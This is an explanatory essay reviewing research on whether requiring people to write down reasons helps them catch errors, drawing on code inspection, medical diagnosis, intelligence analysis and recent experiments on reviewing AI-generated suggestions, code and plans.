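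Requiring reasons for only one verdict can be sensible if the organization knows which error is more common. If reviewers approve too much, it could require reasons only when they accept an output, as researchers have tried with AI suggestions. To avoid biasing the decision either way, it could require reasons for both verdicts, or for a random sample of reviews announced in advance. Random sampling takes less work, but Hoffmann and colleagues did roughly this and found no gain in accuracy.

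### Reasons invented afterward

A justification written after the verdict may have little to do with how the reviewer reached that verdict. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of face photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but in a few trials used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

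People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they had not made, an effect the researchers called *choice blindness*. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. The researchers found very little difference between these explanations and those for genuine choices in how specific, emotional or certain they were.

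As far as anyone could tell, the man wasn't lying. He was asked about the photograph in front of him and came up with a plausible answer. A reviewer who has to give reasons after clicking "accept" is in much the same position, and may sincerely describe checks that had no influence on the verdict. A supervisor would then have trouble telling a careful review from a careless one by how convincing the reasons sound. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments too, the quality of people's justifications was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

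The comparison is limited because attractiveness is a matter of taste, so no fact in the photograph could show that a reason was wrong, whereas reviewers can often cite evidence that someone else can check. The complaint about an "$80 substandard meal for two" counts against Chateau West whether the reviewer found it before or after deciding to reject the recommendation. But a reviewer who has already accepted Chateau West will probably look for an excerpt that praises the food. To give the complaint a chance of changing the verdict, the form has to require evidence about the price before the decision.

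## Which structured review methods find more defects?

Software engineers, doctors and intelligence analysts were looking for mistakes in plausible work long before there was AI output to review. Some of their methods specify what the reviewer must write, such as a description of what a piece of code does or a list of symptoms that don't fit a diagnosis. These methods are more demanding than the antibiotic prompt, which accepted any reason. They also let us examine whether the content of the writing matters more than the amount.

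Most of these experiments counted the defects reviewers found but not the sound work they wrongly criticized. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the catch rate than about sensitivity (d').

### Describing what the code does

In *code reading by stepwise abstraction*, a reviewer works out what a program does from its code and compares the result with the specification, which sets out what the program should do. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, 2012) describes the steps. The reviewer writes a summary of what each of the smallest blocks of consecutive lines achieves, then combines these into summaries of larger blocks until one description covers the whole program. Any difference between that description and the specification is a possible fault.

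Suppose a specification asks for the total price of an order of n items, numbered from 1 to n, and a model writes this code:

```
total = 0
i = 1
while i < n:
    total = total + price[i]
    i = i + 1
return total
```

| Part of the code | What the reviewer writes |
|---|---|
| The first two lines | Start with a total of 0, at item 1 |
| The two lines inside the loop | Add the price of item i to the total and move to the next item |
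| The whole loop | Add the prices of items 1 to n − 1, because the loop stops when i reaches n |
| The whole program | Return the total price of every item except the last |

The specification requires all n items, so the description doesn't match it. For three items at $5, $7 and $4, the code returns $12 instead of $16. The cause is an off-by-one error in the third line, where "<" should be "<=".

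This works only if the reviewer describes the code exactly. A reviewer who wrote only that the loop "adds up the prices" would find that this matches the specification and approve the defective code. If the code had been correct, an exact description would have matched the specification and given the reviewer a good reason to accept it. The method could therefore improve d' and not just make reviewers reject more code.

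The best-known test of the method is Basili and Selby's *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985; published in a journal in 1987). It compared the method with two ways of testing a program by running it. In functional testing, participants chose inputs based on the specification. In structural testing, they chose inputs that would make every statement in the code run at least once, and saw the specification only afterward. Each participant used all three methods, each on a different program. The faults included a routine that reported the length of a list as one less than the true length.

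| Average number of faults found per program | 29 students, 1982 | 13 students, 1983 | 32 professionals, 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 4.10 | 3.00 | 5.09 |
| Functional testing | 4.45 | 3.77 | 4.47 |
| Structural testing | 3.28 | 3.08 | 3.25 |

The professionals, who worked at NASA and a contractor, found 1.24 more faults per program by reading than the average for the two kinds of testing (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.75). As a share of each program's faults, the difference was 16 percentage points. They found about 0.6 more faults per program by reading than by functional testing alone. They also found faults faster by reading, at 3.3 an hour compared with 1.8 for either kind of testing. The students did no better by reading than by functional testing.

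Reading also gave the professionals a better idea of how much they had missed. After each session they estimated what share of the faults they had found. These estimates correlated with the true share at 0.79 after code reading and 0.57 after structural testing, but were unrelated to it after functional testing. Accurate estimates would be useful in oversight, since a reviewer who knows that a review went badly can ask for a second one.

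Juristo and colleagues got a much worse result for code reading in six experiments with computing students. On average, 47% of students found a given fault by reading, compared with 79% and 78% for two kinds of testing. The comparison was unfair to reading because students who read the code had to report the fault, while students who tested the program only had to produce an input that would reveal it. Basili and Selby's testers overlooked about 30% of the faults that were visible in their own output. If Juristo's students did the same, about 56% of them would have found a given fault by testing, compared with 47% by reading.

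Experience could explain why the method worked for the professionals, who had been programming for ten years on average. Describing a loop correctly takes some skill, and a wrong description can hide a fault or suggest one that doesn't exist.

In both experiments, everyone who read the code also summarized it, so the results can't separate the effect of writing the descriptions from the many other differences between code reading and testing.

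### Checklists and perspectives

Most companies that inspect code formally have given reviewers a checklist or no method at all. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, point out that a checklist doesn't require inspectors to document their analysis. An inspector answers yes or no to questions such as whether every variable has a starting value, often with no guidance on how to find out. Checklists also tend to be based on past defects, so inspectors may overlook new kinds.

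In *perspective-based reading*, each inspector takes the role of someone who will use the document and produces something that person would need. An inspector reading as a tester writes test cases, for example, while another might diagram which routines call which. They then answer questions about what they have produced. To write a test for the order total, the tester has to work out the right answer for three items, and may notice that the loop would leave one out.

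Laitenberger and colleagues compared the two methods with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, in one experiment and two repeats. Developers inspected code individually and then met in pairs. Pairs who used perspectives found more distinct defects and spent less effort per defect. But two people who read for different purposes are less likely to find the same defects, so a pair could find more even if neither person reviewed better individually. An organization with one reviewer per change would not benefit from this reduced overlap.

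The advantage did not hold for all documents. *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) pooled experiments and found that on requirements documents, teams using perspective-based reading did better than teams with no set method but worse than teams using checklists. There were also strong signs of researcher bias, which is a reason to discount the more enthusiastic early results.

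Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) tested whether making reviewers follow a checklist step by step would help them find defects. They analyzed the reviews of 67 professional Java developers at an outsourcing company in India, who looked for defects in one small code change and two large ones. One group reviewed however they liked. A second group had an 18-item checklist with at least one item relevant to each defect. A third group had the same items in a guided version, which took them through the code one class and method at a time and made them mark each item before going on.

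The developers found few defects under any condition, averaging 12.5% of those in the small change, 7.5% in one large change and 2.4% in the other. The ordinary checklist seemed to help with the hardest change, and the guided one may have helped with the small change, but neither had a consistent effect. The guided checklist took half an hour longer. Because the developers missed most of the defects, it is hard to tell from this experiment which method is better.

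The real problem may have been that the developers didn't understand the code well. On questions about what the changes did, they averaged 1.21 correct answers out of 2 for the small change, and 1.45 out of 4 and 1.37 out of 3 for the large ones. A checklist can direct reviewers to a line without ensuring that they understand it. Reviewers also only had to click to mark an item as checked, so neither version required the kind of description that stepwise abstraction does.

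Following written steps can help with debugging, a task related to review. *Explicit Programming Strategies* (2019) reports that programmers who followed an explicit debugging strategy made significantly more progress in locating a fault than those who chose their own approach. Both groups already knew that the program was faulty, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether anything is wrong.

Some of a checklist's benefit may come just from telling reviewers what to look for. In the *Less is More* (2022) experiment, developers asked to focus on security were about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability as those who were not. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the change, made no significant further difference. To catch one known kind of flaw, a single sentence of instruction might provide most of the benefit of a checklist.

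*A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the field, concludes that no review strategy is best in every situation and that checklists help with complex reviews but may make simple ones worse. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) found that highly regarded reviewers examining real code changes worked opportunistically, adapting to what they saw. A rigid form could interfere with that, although the study did not compare their accuracy with and without one.

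### Findings for and against a diagnosis

Doctors can check their first impressions using a procedure called *deliberate reflection*, developed by Sílvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and colleagues. As *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* explains, the doctor reads the case and gives an initial diagnosis. The doctor then lists the findings that support it, the findings that contradict it, and the findings that would be expected if it were correct but are absent. Next, the doctor proposes alternative diagnoses, makes the same lists for each, and decides which diagnosis is most likely.

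A doctor who first suspects pneumonia might list cough and fever as evidence for it, a swollen calf as evidence against it, and a shadow on the chest X-ray as an expected finding that is absent. A blood clot in the lung would explain the swollen calf and the clear X-ray, so making these lists gives the doctor a reason to reconsider. Listing absent findings is especially useful because nothing in the case notes draws attention to them.

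In a 2010 experiment by Mamede and colleagues, 36 internal medicine residents first evaluated diagnoses for six cases. They then quickly diagnosed new cases, four of which resembled the earlier ones but had different causes. Finally, they reconsidered those four using deliberate reflection.

| Average number of correct diagnoses, out of 4 | Quick diagnosis | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| First-year residents | 2.03 | 2.31 |
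| Second-year residents | 1.55 | 2.03 |

Reflection raised accuracy by 7 percentage points among first-year residents and 12 points among second-year residents. The second-year residents had been more inclined to repeat a diagnosis they had recently seen, and reflection corrected some of those mistakes. But all the residents reflected on cases they had already diagnosed, and no comparison group reread the cases without reflecting, so some of the gain could have come from the second reading.

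*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) notes that reflection had improved accuracy in internal medicine and general practice. Two reviews also rank it among the most consistently successful ways of reducing diagnostic error. The benefit seems to depend on how difficult the case is. In a 2008 study by Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte, reflection helped residents with complex cases but made no difference with simple ones.

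In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018), 186 fourth- and fifth-year medical students diagnosed fictional cases by first impression or with a short or long version of guided reflection. Neither version led to more accurate diagnoses than first impressions. One plausible reason is that the students didn't know the diseases well enough to notice when an expected sign was missing.

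A reviewer of AI output could use the same three lists. For the Nashville recommendation, the absent finding would be evidence that Chateau West is cheap. A reviewer who had to write down the features of a good budget choice would expect a low price tier, but would find that Chateau West is in the third of four tiers.

### Competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts use a similar method called *analysis of competing hypotheses*. The analyst draws a matrix with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. They then favor the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to stop people from collecting support for the explanation they already prefer. American and British government handbooks recommend it.

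Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts to work with or without the method on a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all of its steps. The evidence on whether it reduced bias toward a favored explanation was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

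*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reported on the probability judgments from the same experiment. Analysts who used the method gave less coherent answers, such as probabilities that did not add up properly, and were marginally less accurate than the others. Both papers use the same analysts, so they amount to one disappointing result.

The way the method counts evidence may be part of the problem. Dhami and colleagues explain that it can depart from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities in light of evidence, when some explanations are much more likely than others before the evidence is considered. Suppose an automated software test fails. In the past, 90% of such failures came from the network and 10% from bugs in the code. The test fails again on a second run, as happens with 30% of network failures and 60% of bugs. An analyst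 filling in the matrix would probably count the repeat as evidence against the network and for a bug. But of 1,000 failures, 900 would come from the network and 270 of those would repeat, while 100 would come from bugs and 60 of those would repeat. The network would still be the cause of 82% of the repeated failures.

Analysts who used the method in the experiment were also less likely to account for such background rates. This could matter in AI oversight, where most outputs may be sound. A reviewer who fills in a matrix of suspicious signs but forgets how rarely flaws occur will raise too many false alarms.

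### Rationales from paid labelers

Companies and researchers pay many people online to label data, for example by rating whether a web page answers a search query. These workers are quick and often careless, so researchers have tried asking them to explain their labels. These experiments help separate the effect of writing a reason from the effect of reading one.

In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues required workers to support each relevance rating with an excerpt copied from the page. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of this research, concludes from more than 10,000 judgments that the requirement made ratings more reliable. Once workers had some experience with the task, finding an excerpt took almost no extra time.

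The ratings improved before anyone else used the excerpts, which is evidence that giving a reason helps the person who gives it. Copying an excerpt takes little writing, but a worker can't do it without looking at the page. The requirement may also have put off people who intended to click at random, which would improve the ratings on average even if no individual judged better.

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) studied the effect of reading other people's reasons. Some workers justified their answers, and others reconsidered their own after reading an argument for the opposite view. This improved individual workers' accuracy by 20%. The gain came from reading a counterargument, so it is not evidence that writing a justification makes the writer more accurate.

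Drapeau and colleagues also got better results by counting only the answers of workers who had written complex explanations. The explanations helped the researchers choose whom to trust. Asking a careless worker for a longer explanation would not necessarily produce the same improvement, because careful people may already tend to write more.

Letting workers respond to each other's reasoning seems to help further. *Cicero* describes a system in which workers who disagree discuss their answers live. The system raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on a task about what a sentence implies, compared with 6.8 points for earlier systems. An organization that collects written reasons but doesn't have workers discuss them would miss this benefit.

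### More words or a better comparison?

Many of the successful methods make the reviewer compare two things that might not match. The code reader compares a description with a specification, the doctor compares a patient with the usual picture of a disease, and the labeler has to find a passage that supports the rating. In each case, the reviewer checks against something that does not depend on their first impression. Perhaps these methods work because of that comparison, and the amount of writing hardly matters.

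Two older experiments in *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) come closest to testing this. People answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that they were right. They were overconfident, as people usually are on such questions.

In the first experiment, 68 people answered some questions normally and others after listing every reason they could think of for and against both possible answers. Listing reasons reduced their average confidence from 72.0% to 69.7%. The share of correct answers rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, but this rise was not statistically reliable. Overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8.

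The second experiment varied the kind of reason people wrote. After choosing an answer, they wrote a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each, and then gave their confidence. Calibration error in the table is the average squared gap between the probability people gave and how often they were right, so zero means perfect calibration.

| Reason required | Correct answers, without and with reasons | Overconfidence, in percentage points | Calibration error |
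|---|---|---|---|
| For the chosen answer | 62.4%, 62.2% | 9.8, 9.4 | 0.020, 0.018 |
| Against the chosen answer | 63.8%, 65.3% | 7.4, 5.2 | 0.015, 0.009 |
| One of each | 64.5%, 64.6% | 6.7, 5.7 | 0.012, 0.006 |

Only the group that wrote opposing reasons had a statistically reliable improvement in calibration. Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, which Koriat and colleagues suggest is because people think of supporting reasons anyway. Both groups wrote about the same amount, so this result counts against the idea that any writing helps.

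The contrast is less sharp than it first appears. Calibration error fell by 0.006 both for people who wrote an opposing reason and for people who wrote one supporting and one opposing reason, although only the opposing group's drop was reliable. The researchers excluded 11 people from the opposing group because they mostly wrote supporting reasons. The result held when they were included, but their responses show how hard people find it to argue against themselves. Reviewers asked for "any concerns" on a form could easily write reassurances instead.

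Reviewers can also become better calibrated without detecting more flaws. A reviewer who is right 65% of the time becomes perfectly calibrated by lowering their confidence from 75% to 65%, even if they catch nothing new. Calibration does not always improve, either. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers predicted whether they would achieve their goals in a case, and those who first wrote down why they might not were no better calibrated than the others.

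Analysis of competing hypotheses is the hardest method to reconcile with the idea that comparison helps, because it consists almost entirely of comparisons and still failed to help. The difference may be that a specification settles what the code should do, while its matrix leaves out how likely each explanation was to begin with. Comparing against an incomplete standard can mislead even a careful reviewer.

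Reviewers also need enough skill to make the comparison. The students who gained nothing from guided reflection may not have known the diseases well enough, and the Java developers often misunderstood the code. A lack of skill could therefore explain several of the failures, but this explanation is post hoc. None of these experiments varied the standard and the amount of writing separately.

A study could separate the effect of writing a summary from the effect of comparing code with its specification by giving three groups the same code and the same amount of time. The first group would summarize the code and check the summary against the specification. The second would write an equally long summary without seeing the specification, and the third would compare the code with the specification without writing anything. If the comparison is what matters, the first and third groups should tell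 flawed code from sound code about equally well, and the second should do worse. If the first group clearly did better than the third, that would be evidence that writing also helps.

The evidence so far fits the idea that comparison helps reviewers find defects better than the idea that writing more does. Reviewers therefore need to write their description from the code itself, preferably before reading the model's account, and an organization's review form should reflect this. AI models often supply a fluent summary of their own work, which reviewers can copy. Suppose the code leaves the last item out of a total, but the model's summary says it "adds up the prices of all items." A reviewer who copies that phrase and checks it against the specification will find a match and miss the error.

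Some AI output has no specification to check against, such as a research summary or strategic advice on a question that nobody framed precisely. The reviewer could first write down what a good answer would have to include, much as a doctor lists the findings a diagnosis should produce. That list would reflect only what the reviewer knows, so the method would be weakest when the output draws on much that the reviewer doesn't know.

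## Do people catch more AI errors when they must write down their reasons?

A 2026 classroom experiment suggests that they do. Students who had to write a reason for each decision accepted far fewer flawed AI suggestions than students who gave no reasons, and they accepted sound ones at least as often. This looks like better judgment and not just more caution. But the result comes from one course, and the students who wrote reasons also spent much longer on the task.

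### How people do without help

Coding agents make it easy to approve work without really evaluating it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect, which participants could find only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or running their own tests. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

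Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organization that sent only low-confidence reviews to a second person would have missed most of these failures.

One hidden defect was that code keeping a running total of a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. The researchers categorized what participants did to see how thoroughly they had checked the code.

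| How far participants got | Hidden defects, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Nearly everyone checked something. The biggest drop-off came at the next step, where in 23 cases people ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realize what it meant.

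Many of the people who missed a defect could honestly have written "I tested it and it works." These results suggest that a written reason would have to state which requirement the reviewer tested and what result would have revealed a fault. A form requiring those two details would target the step where most of them stopped, but Dissanayake and colleagues did not test any such form.

Detection improved for other reasons. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. More of their checks led them to the defect in the second round, though they didn't check more often. A visible failure may also have made people briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, so it could easily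 be a fluke.

The experiment measured how many defects people fixed but did not report how often they wrongly changed correct code, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and explanations, rated how much they agreed with each score, and could change their own. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away, and they analyzed 26 of these planted errors.

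The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and with 10% of the AI's correct ones. Those rates imply a d' of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, meaning the experts could tell good scores from bad ones moderately well but leaned strongly toward agreeing with the AI. They caught 29% of the errors two points off and 55% of those four points off.

The experts rarely changed their own scores, doing so in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a problem without acting on it. That seems too harsh, because the experts had scored every video before they saw the AI's scores. An expert who noticed a bad AI score and trusted their own had nothing to revise. Asking the experts to approve or block the AI's score would have been a better test of whether they act on the problems they notice.

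One video contained a kind of error that writing down reasons was unlikely to help experts catch. Its narration puts DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI judge flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation when they first scored the video, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

### A reason for every decision

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, directly tested the effect of written reasons in a data science course at a US university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using data to test their position in a debate about teaching. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for revising the proposal. The researchers had instructed the model to make four suggestions sound and four flawed, with one of each kind for theory, data, analysis and writing. A note on the screen warned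 that AI content can include mistakes.

The researchers randomly assigned students to groups. One group of 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for each acceptance or rejection, so they could not avoid writing by choosing one over the other.

| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
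| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Catch rate, H | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| False alarm rate, F | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 0.49 | 1.31 |
| Criterion, c | 0.63 | 0.43 |

The last two rows are a rough calculation from the pooled rates, which treats all students as alike and all suggestions of one kind as equally hard to judge. Even so, the difference is large. If writing reasons had only made students readier to reject suggestions, leaving d' at 0.49, students who caught 59% of the flawed suggestions would also have rejected about 40% of the sound ones, rather than the 14% they did reject.

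Tao and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a statistical model that accounts for differences between students and between suggestions. Writing reasons lowered the odds that a student would accept a flawed suggestion by about 73%. It slightly raised the odds that a student would accept a sound one, but that increase could be due to chance.

In the group that only made decisions, 31% of students accepted all eight suggestions. So did 32% of a third group of 62 students, who could accept everything in one step, as commercial AI tools often allow. Making people decide on each item separately therefore seems to have achieved little by itself. Among students who wrote reasons, 16% accepted everything, but the difference from the decision-only group narrowly missed statistical significance.

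Having fewer of these students explains only part of the improvement. The reported rates imply that the other students accepted about 49% of flawed suggestions when they didn't have to write reasons and 30% when they did. For sound suggestions, the figures are 73% and 83%. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because requiring reasons may have changed which students remained in it.

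### Catching a flaw for the wrong reason

The four flaws were of different kinds, and students who wrote reasons accepted each less often. The third column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if writing reasons had no effect. The last column shows how many of the 64 students who wrote reasons gave a relevant objection.

| Flaw | What the suggestion did | p | Relevant objection |
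|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Offered an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references | 0.002 | 14 mentioned a factual error |
| Lack of context | Recommended an irrelevant source of data | 0.017 | 20 said it was outside the topic or scope |
| Invalid inference | Interpreted possible results illogically | 0.026 | 22 found the flaw in the logic |
| Wrong genre | Put the main hypothesis after a long background section | 0.006 | 9 cited the conventions of the genre |

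The fabricated theory is the most worrying case. It produced the clearest difference between the groups, but most students who rejected it did not notice it was made up. Twenty-four said it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. One student asked, "why would I propose evidence that goes against that?"

The student would also have rejected a genuine theory on those grounds if it supported the other side, and might well have accepted an invented theory that supported their own. Few of these rejections were what Chen and colleagues, in the restaurant task, called right-reason hits. The d' of 1.3 therefore probably overstates how well the students would detect fabrications that suited their argument.

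A few students did check. One reported that the theory could not be verified and that the journal's name sounded invented. Others relied on what they already knew about how people learn, and at least one didn't accept the suggestion because they weren't sure the claim was true. Nobody knows how many students in the other group had equally good reasons, because they didn't write any down. The rule made students reject more flawed suggestions, but the experiment can't show whether more of them understood what was wrong.

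### Thin reasons, large effect

Many of the reasons were very short. Students who accepted a flawed suggestion most often praised it without saying why it suited their proposal, with comments such as "stronger evidence" or "worth adding". Some relied on a general rule, such as that more data always makes results more credible. Some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the same comment, "Not really necessary".

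Seven other students accepted the change of structure because it would improve the flow or readability, repeating the benefit stated in the AI's suggestion.

The large improvement is surprising given how poor the reasons were. Perhaps a minority of students thought hard and produced most of the gain. Or students may have looked more carefully because they knew they would have to give a reason, then summarized a decent judgment in three words. If so, a supervisor could not use the quality of the reasons to tell which judgments were good. Hoffmann and colleagues found the same problem with their participants' justifications.

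A third possible explanation is that students spent longer on their decisions when they had to give reasons. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for the eight decisions was 121 seconds without reasons and 297 seconds with them, or about 15 and 37 seconds per suggestion. Some of the extra time went into typing, but students could also have spent some of it rereading the suggestions.

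Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of writing reasons from that of the time and effort involved. They propose an experiment in which another group writes something equally long that does not evaluate the suggestion. Much of the research in the self-explanation meta-analysis has the same weakness. Until somebody runs the proposed experiment, Tao and colleagues' conclusion that articulation made the difference goes beyond the evidence.

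The paper also considers whether the request for reasons tipped students off that some suggestions were bad. If it had made them generally suspicious, they should also have rejected more of the sound suggestions, and they didn't. This is a good argument against suspicion as the whole explanation, but a hint could still have prompted students to read more closely, which would raise d'.

### Would it work outside the classroom?

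Requiring written reasons takes little extra time per additional flaw caught when flaws are common. In this experiment half the suggestions were flawed, and students who wrote reasons caught about one more flaw each than students who did not. Based on the difference in median times, they spent about three more minutes per extra flaw caught. If only 1 suggestion in 20 were flawed, the same gain in the catch rate would take about half an hour of extra work per extra flaw caught. That estimate optimistically assumes that people stay equally alert when flaws are rare. Half an hour may be too much for a student essay, but it would be well worth spending on hospital software.

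Several other features limit how far the result applies. The activity was ungraded, so students had little reason to try hard, and professional reviewers might respond differently. All the students came from one course and did one kind of writing. Tao and colleagues did not assess whether the revised proposals were better, or whether students who had written reasons were better at judging later suggestions when no longer asked for reasons. Any such benefit may fade, since most of the benefit in the antibiotic trial was gone a year after the prompts ended.

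A few of the false alarms may also have been correct rejections. When the first author checked a sample of 152 suggestions, all the flawed ones had their intended flaw, but five of the supposedly sound ones had problems too. Three overstated a theory, one proposed an unsuitable analysis and one described a writing problem that didn't exist. Rejecting any of these five would have counted as an error and lowered the group's measured accuracy.

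The rule may mostly help people who already know the subject. Some of the students who spotted the fabricated theory did so because they knew something about theories of learning. Tao and colleagues point out that the rule could therefore widen the gap between stronger and weaker students. They could not test this because the activity was anonymous and they had not measured what students knew beforehand.

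Tao and colleagues cite a report that instructors in Australia already require students to keep a "decision log", with 50 to 75 words of justification for each AI output they accept or reject. These entries are much longer than most of the reasons in the experiment, which did not vary the length. Shorter entries with more specific content, such as the source a student looked up to check a reference, might do as much to improve students' decisions.

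### Making people stop and think

Designers have also tried to keep people from accepting AI output automatically by using *cognitive forcing functions*, features that interrupt a task to make people think before they go on. The idea comes from fields such as aviation and medicine, where a surgical team might pause to run through a checklist. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in 2021, with measures that, according to Tao and colleagues, included delaying the AI's suggestion and showing it only on request. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, but the most effective designs tended to be the ones people found most annoying.

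A delay or a request button interrupts people without making them put a reason into words. Their success is therefore evidence that interruption itself helps, and part of the benefit of written reasons could come from it. Interruption doesn't explain the whole benefit in Tao and colleagues' experiment, though, because having to decide on each suggestion separately was also a kind of interruption and appeared to have no effect.

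Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested more pointed interruptions on 214 people. Participants reviewed five plans that an AI system had written for tasks such as analyzing product reviews or summarizing a news article, along with the draft that followed from each plan. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One had an incorrect step, one lacked an essential step and one included irrelevant steps. Before giving a final judgment, participants did one of the following:

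- They went straight on, with no extra question.
- They picked at least one step of the plan and identified an assumption behind it, from a list or in their own words.
- They chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- They answered both the assumptions question and the what-if question.

People who looked for assumptions judged the plans more accurately than people who answered the what-if question, and they accepted flawed plans less often. But after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no group differed reliably on either measure from the group with no question. The experiment is therefore evidence that one question works better than the other, but not good evidence that either works better than asking no question.

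Even the ranking of the groups is somewhat uncertain, because the paper's two analyses give different results. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw results, but the least accurate in an analysis that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks. In the adjusted analysis, accuracy was 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the group with no question, and 58% for the what-if group.

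The adjusted analysis may have mistakenly swapped correct and incorrect answers. It also reverses the task results, with people doing worse on the flawed plans in the raw data but better on them in the adjusted data. If there was a swap, the adjusted accuracy would be 67% for the assumptions group and 48% for the group with no question, a respectable gain. The researchers describe the two analyses as consistent, so this explanation remains a guess.

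This was also a weak test of articulation. Everyone in the experiment, including the people who got no question, wrote feedback on the AI's plan and draft and could earn a bonus for doing it well. The experiment therefore tested only the effect of adding a question to a written review. Participants who looked for assumptions could often answer by choosing from a list, which takes little articulation.

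People rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful, but it did not reliably improve their accuracy. An organization that chose its review form by surveying its reviewers could therefore end up using a longer form without catching more errors.

Ghosh and colleagues describe an experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) on techniques for keeping novice programmers engaged with AI-written code and helping them learn. The most effective technique had learners reason through the structure of a program step by step before they saw the AI's code. This resembles the advice to write down what a good answer must contain before reading the model's. But because the aim was engagement and learning, the result is only weak evidence about whether learners would notice a bug in the code.

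Attempts to improve how people use AI advice have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. The studies tested many kinds of intervention, most of which did not involve writing reasons. The review classifies the effect as positive in seven studies and negative in five, and finds no explicit effect in another six. Twenty of the studies used novices. Given these results, a gain as large as the one in Tao and colleagues' experiment would be unusual, and a second experiment might well find a smaller one.

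### Critiques that the model has to use

Reviewers can easily write superficial reasons when nothing depends on them. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by making the model act on what the reviewer writes. The model drafts a detailed video caption of up to 400 words. A trained annotator then writes a critique explaining what is wrong or missing and how to fix it, and the model uses the critique to revise the caption. If errors remain, the annotator improves the critique and the model tries again.

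A critique such as "not accurate" would give the model too little information to fix the mistake, so the annotator would see it again in the next version. Vague reasons create more work for the person who writes them. But in Tao and colleagues' experiment, students could write "Not really necessary" without having to do more work.

The annotators were also far from typical reviewers. After six rounds of exams, Cen and colleagues selected about 3% of more than 600 applicants, all with experience in fields such as filmmaking. Those selected then trained for a month. A second person reviewed every critique and revised caption. Annotators earned a bonus when this reviewer found no errors, and reviewers earned one for each valid correction.

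To test whether the quality of the critiques matters, the researchers trained a model on several versions of them, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to damage good critiques in specific ways. For example, if a good critique says that a man in the video is wearing black, not white, the inaccurate version says he is wearing blue, not white, and the unhelpful version says only that he is not wearing white. The incomplete version leaves out a needed correction.

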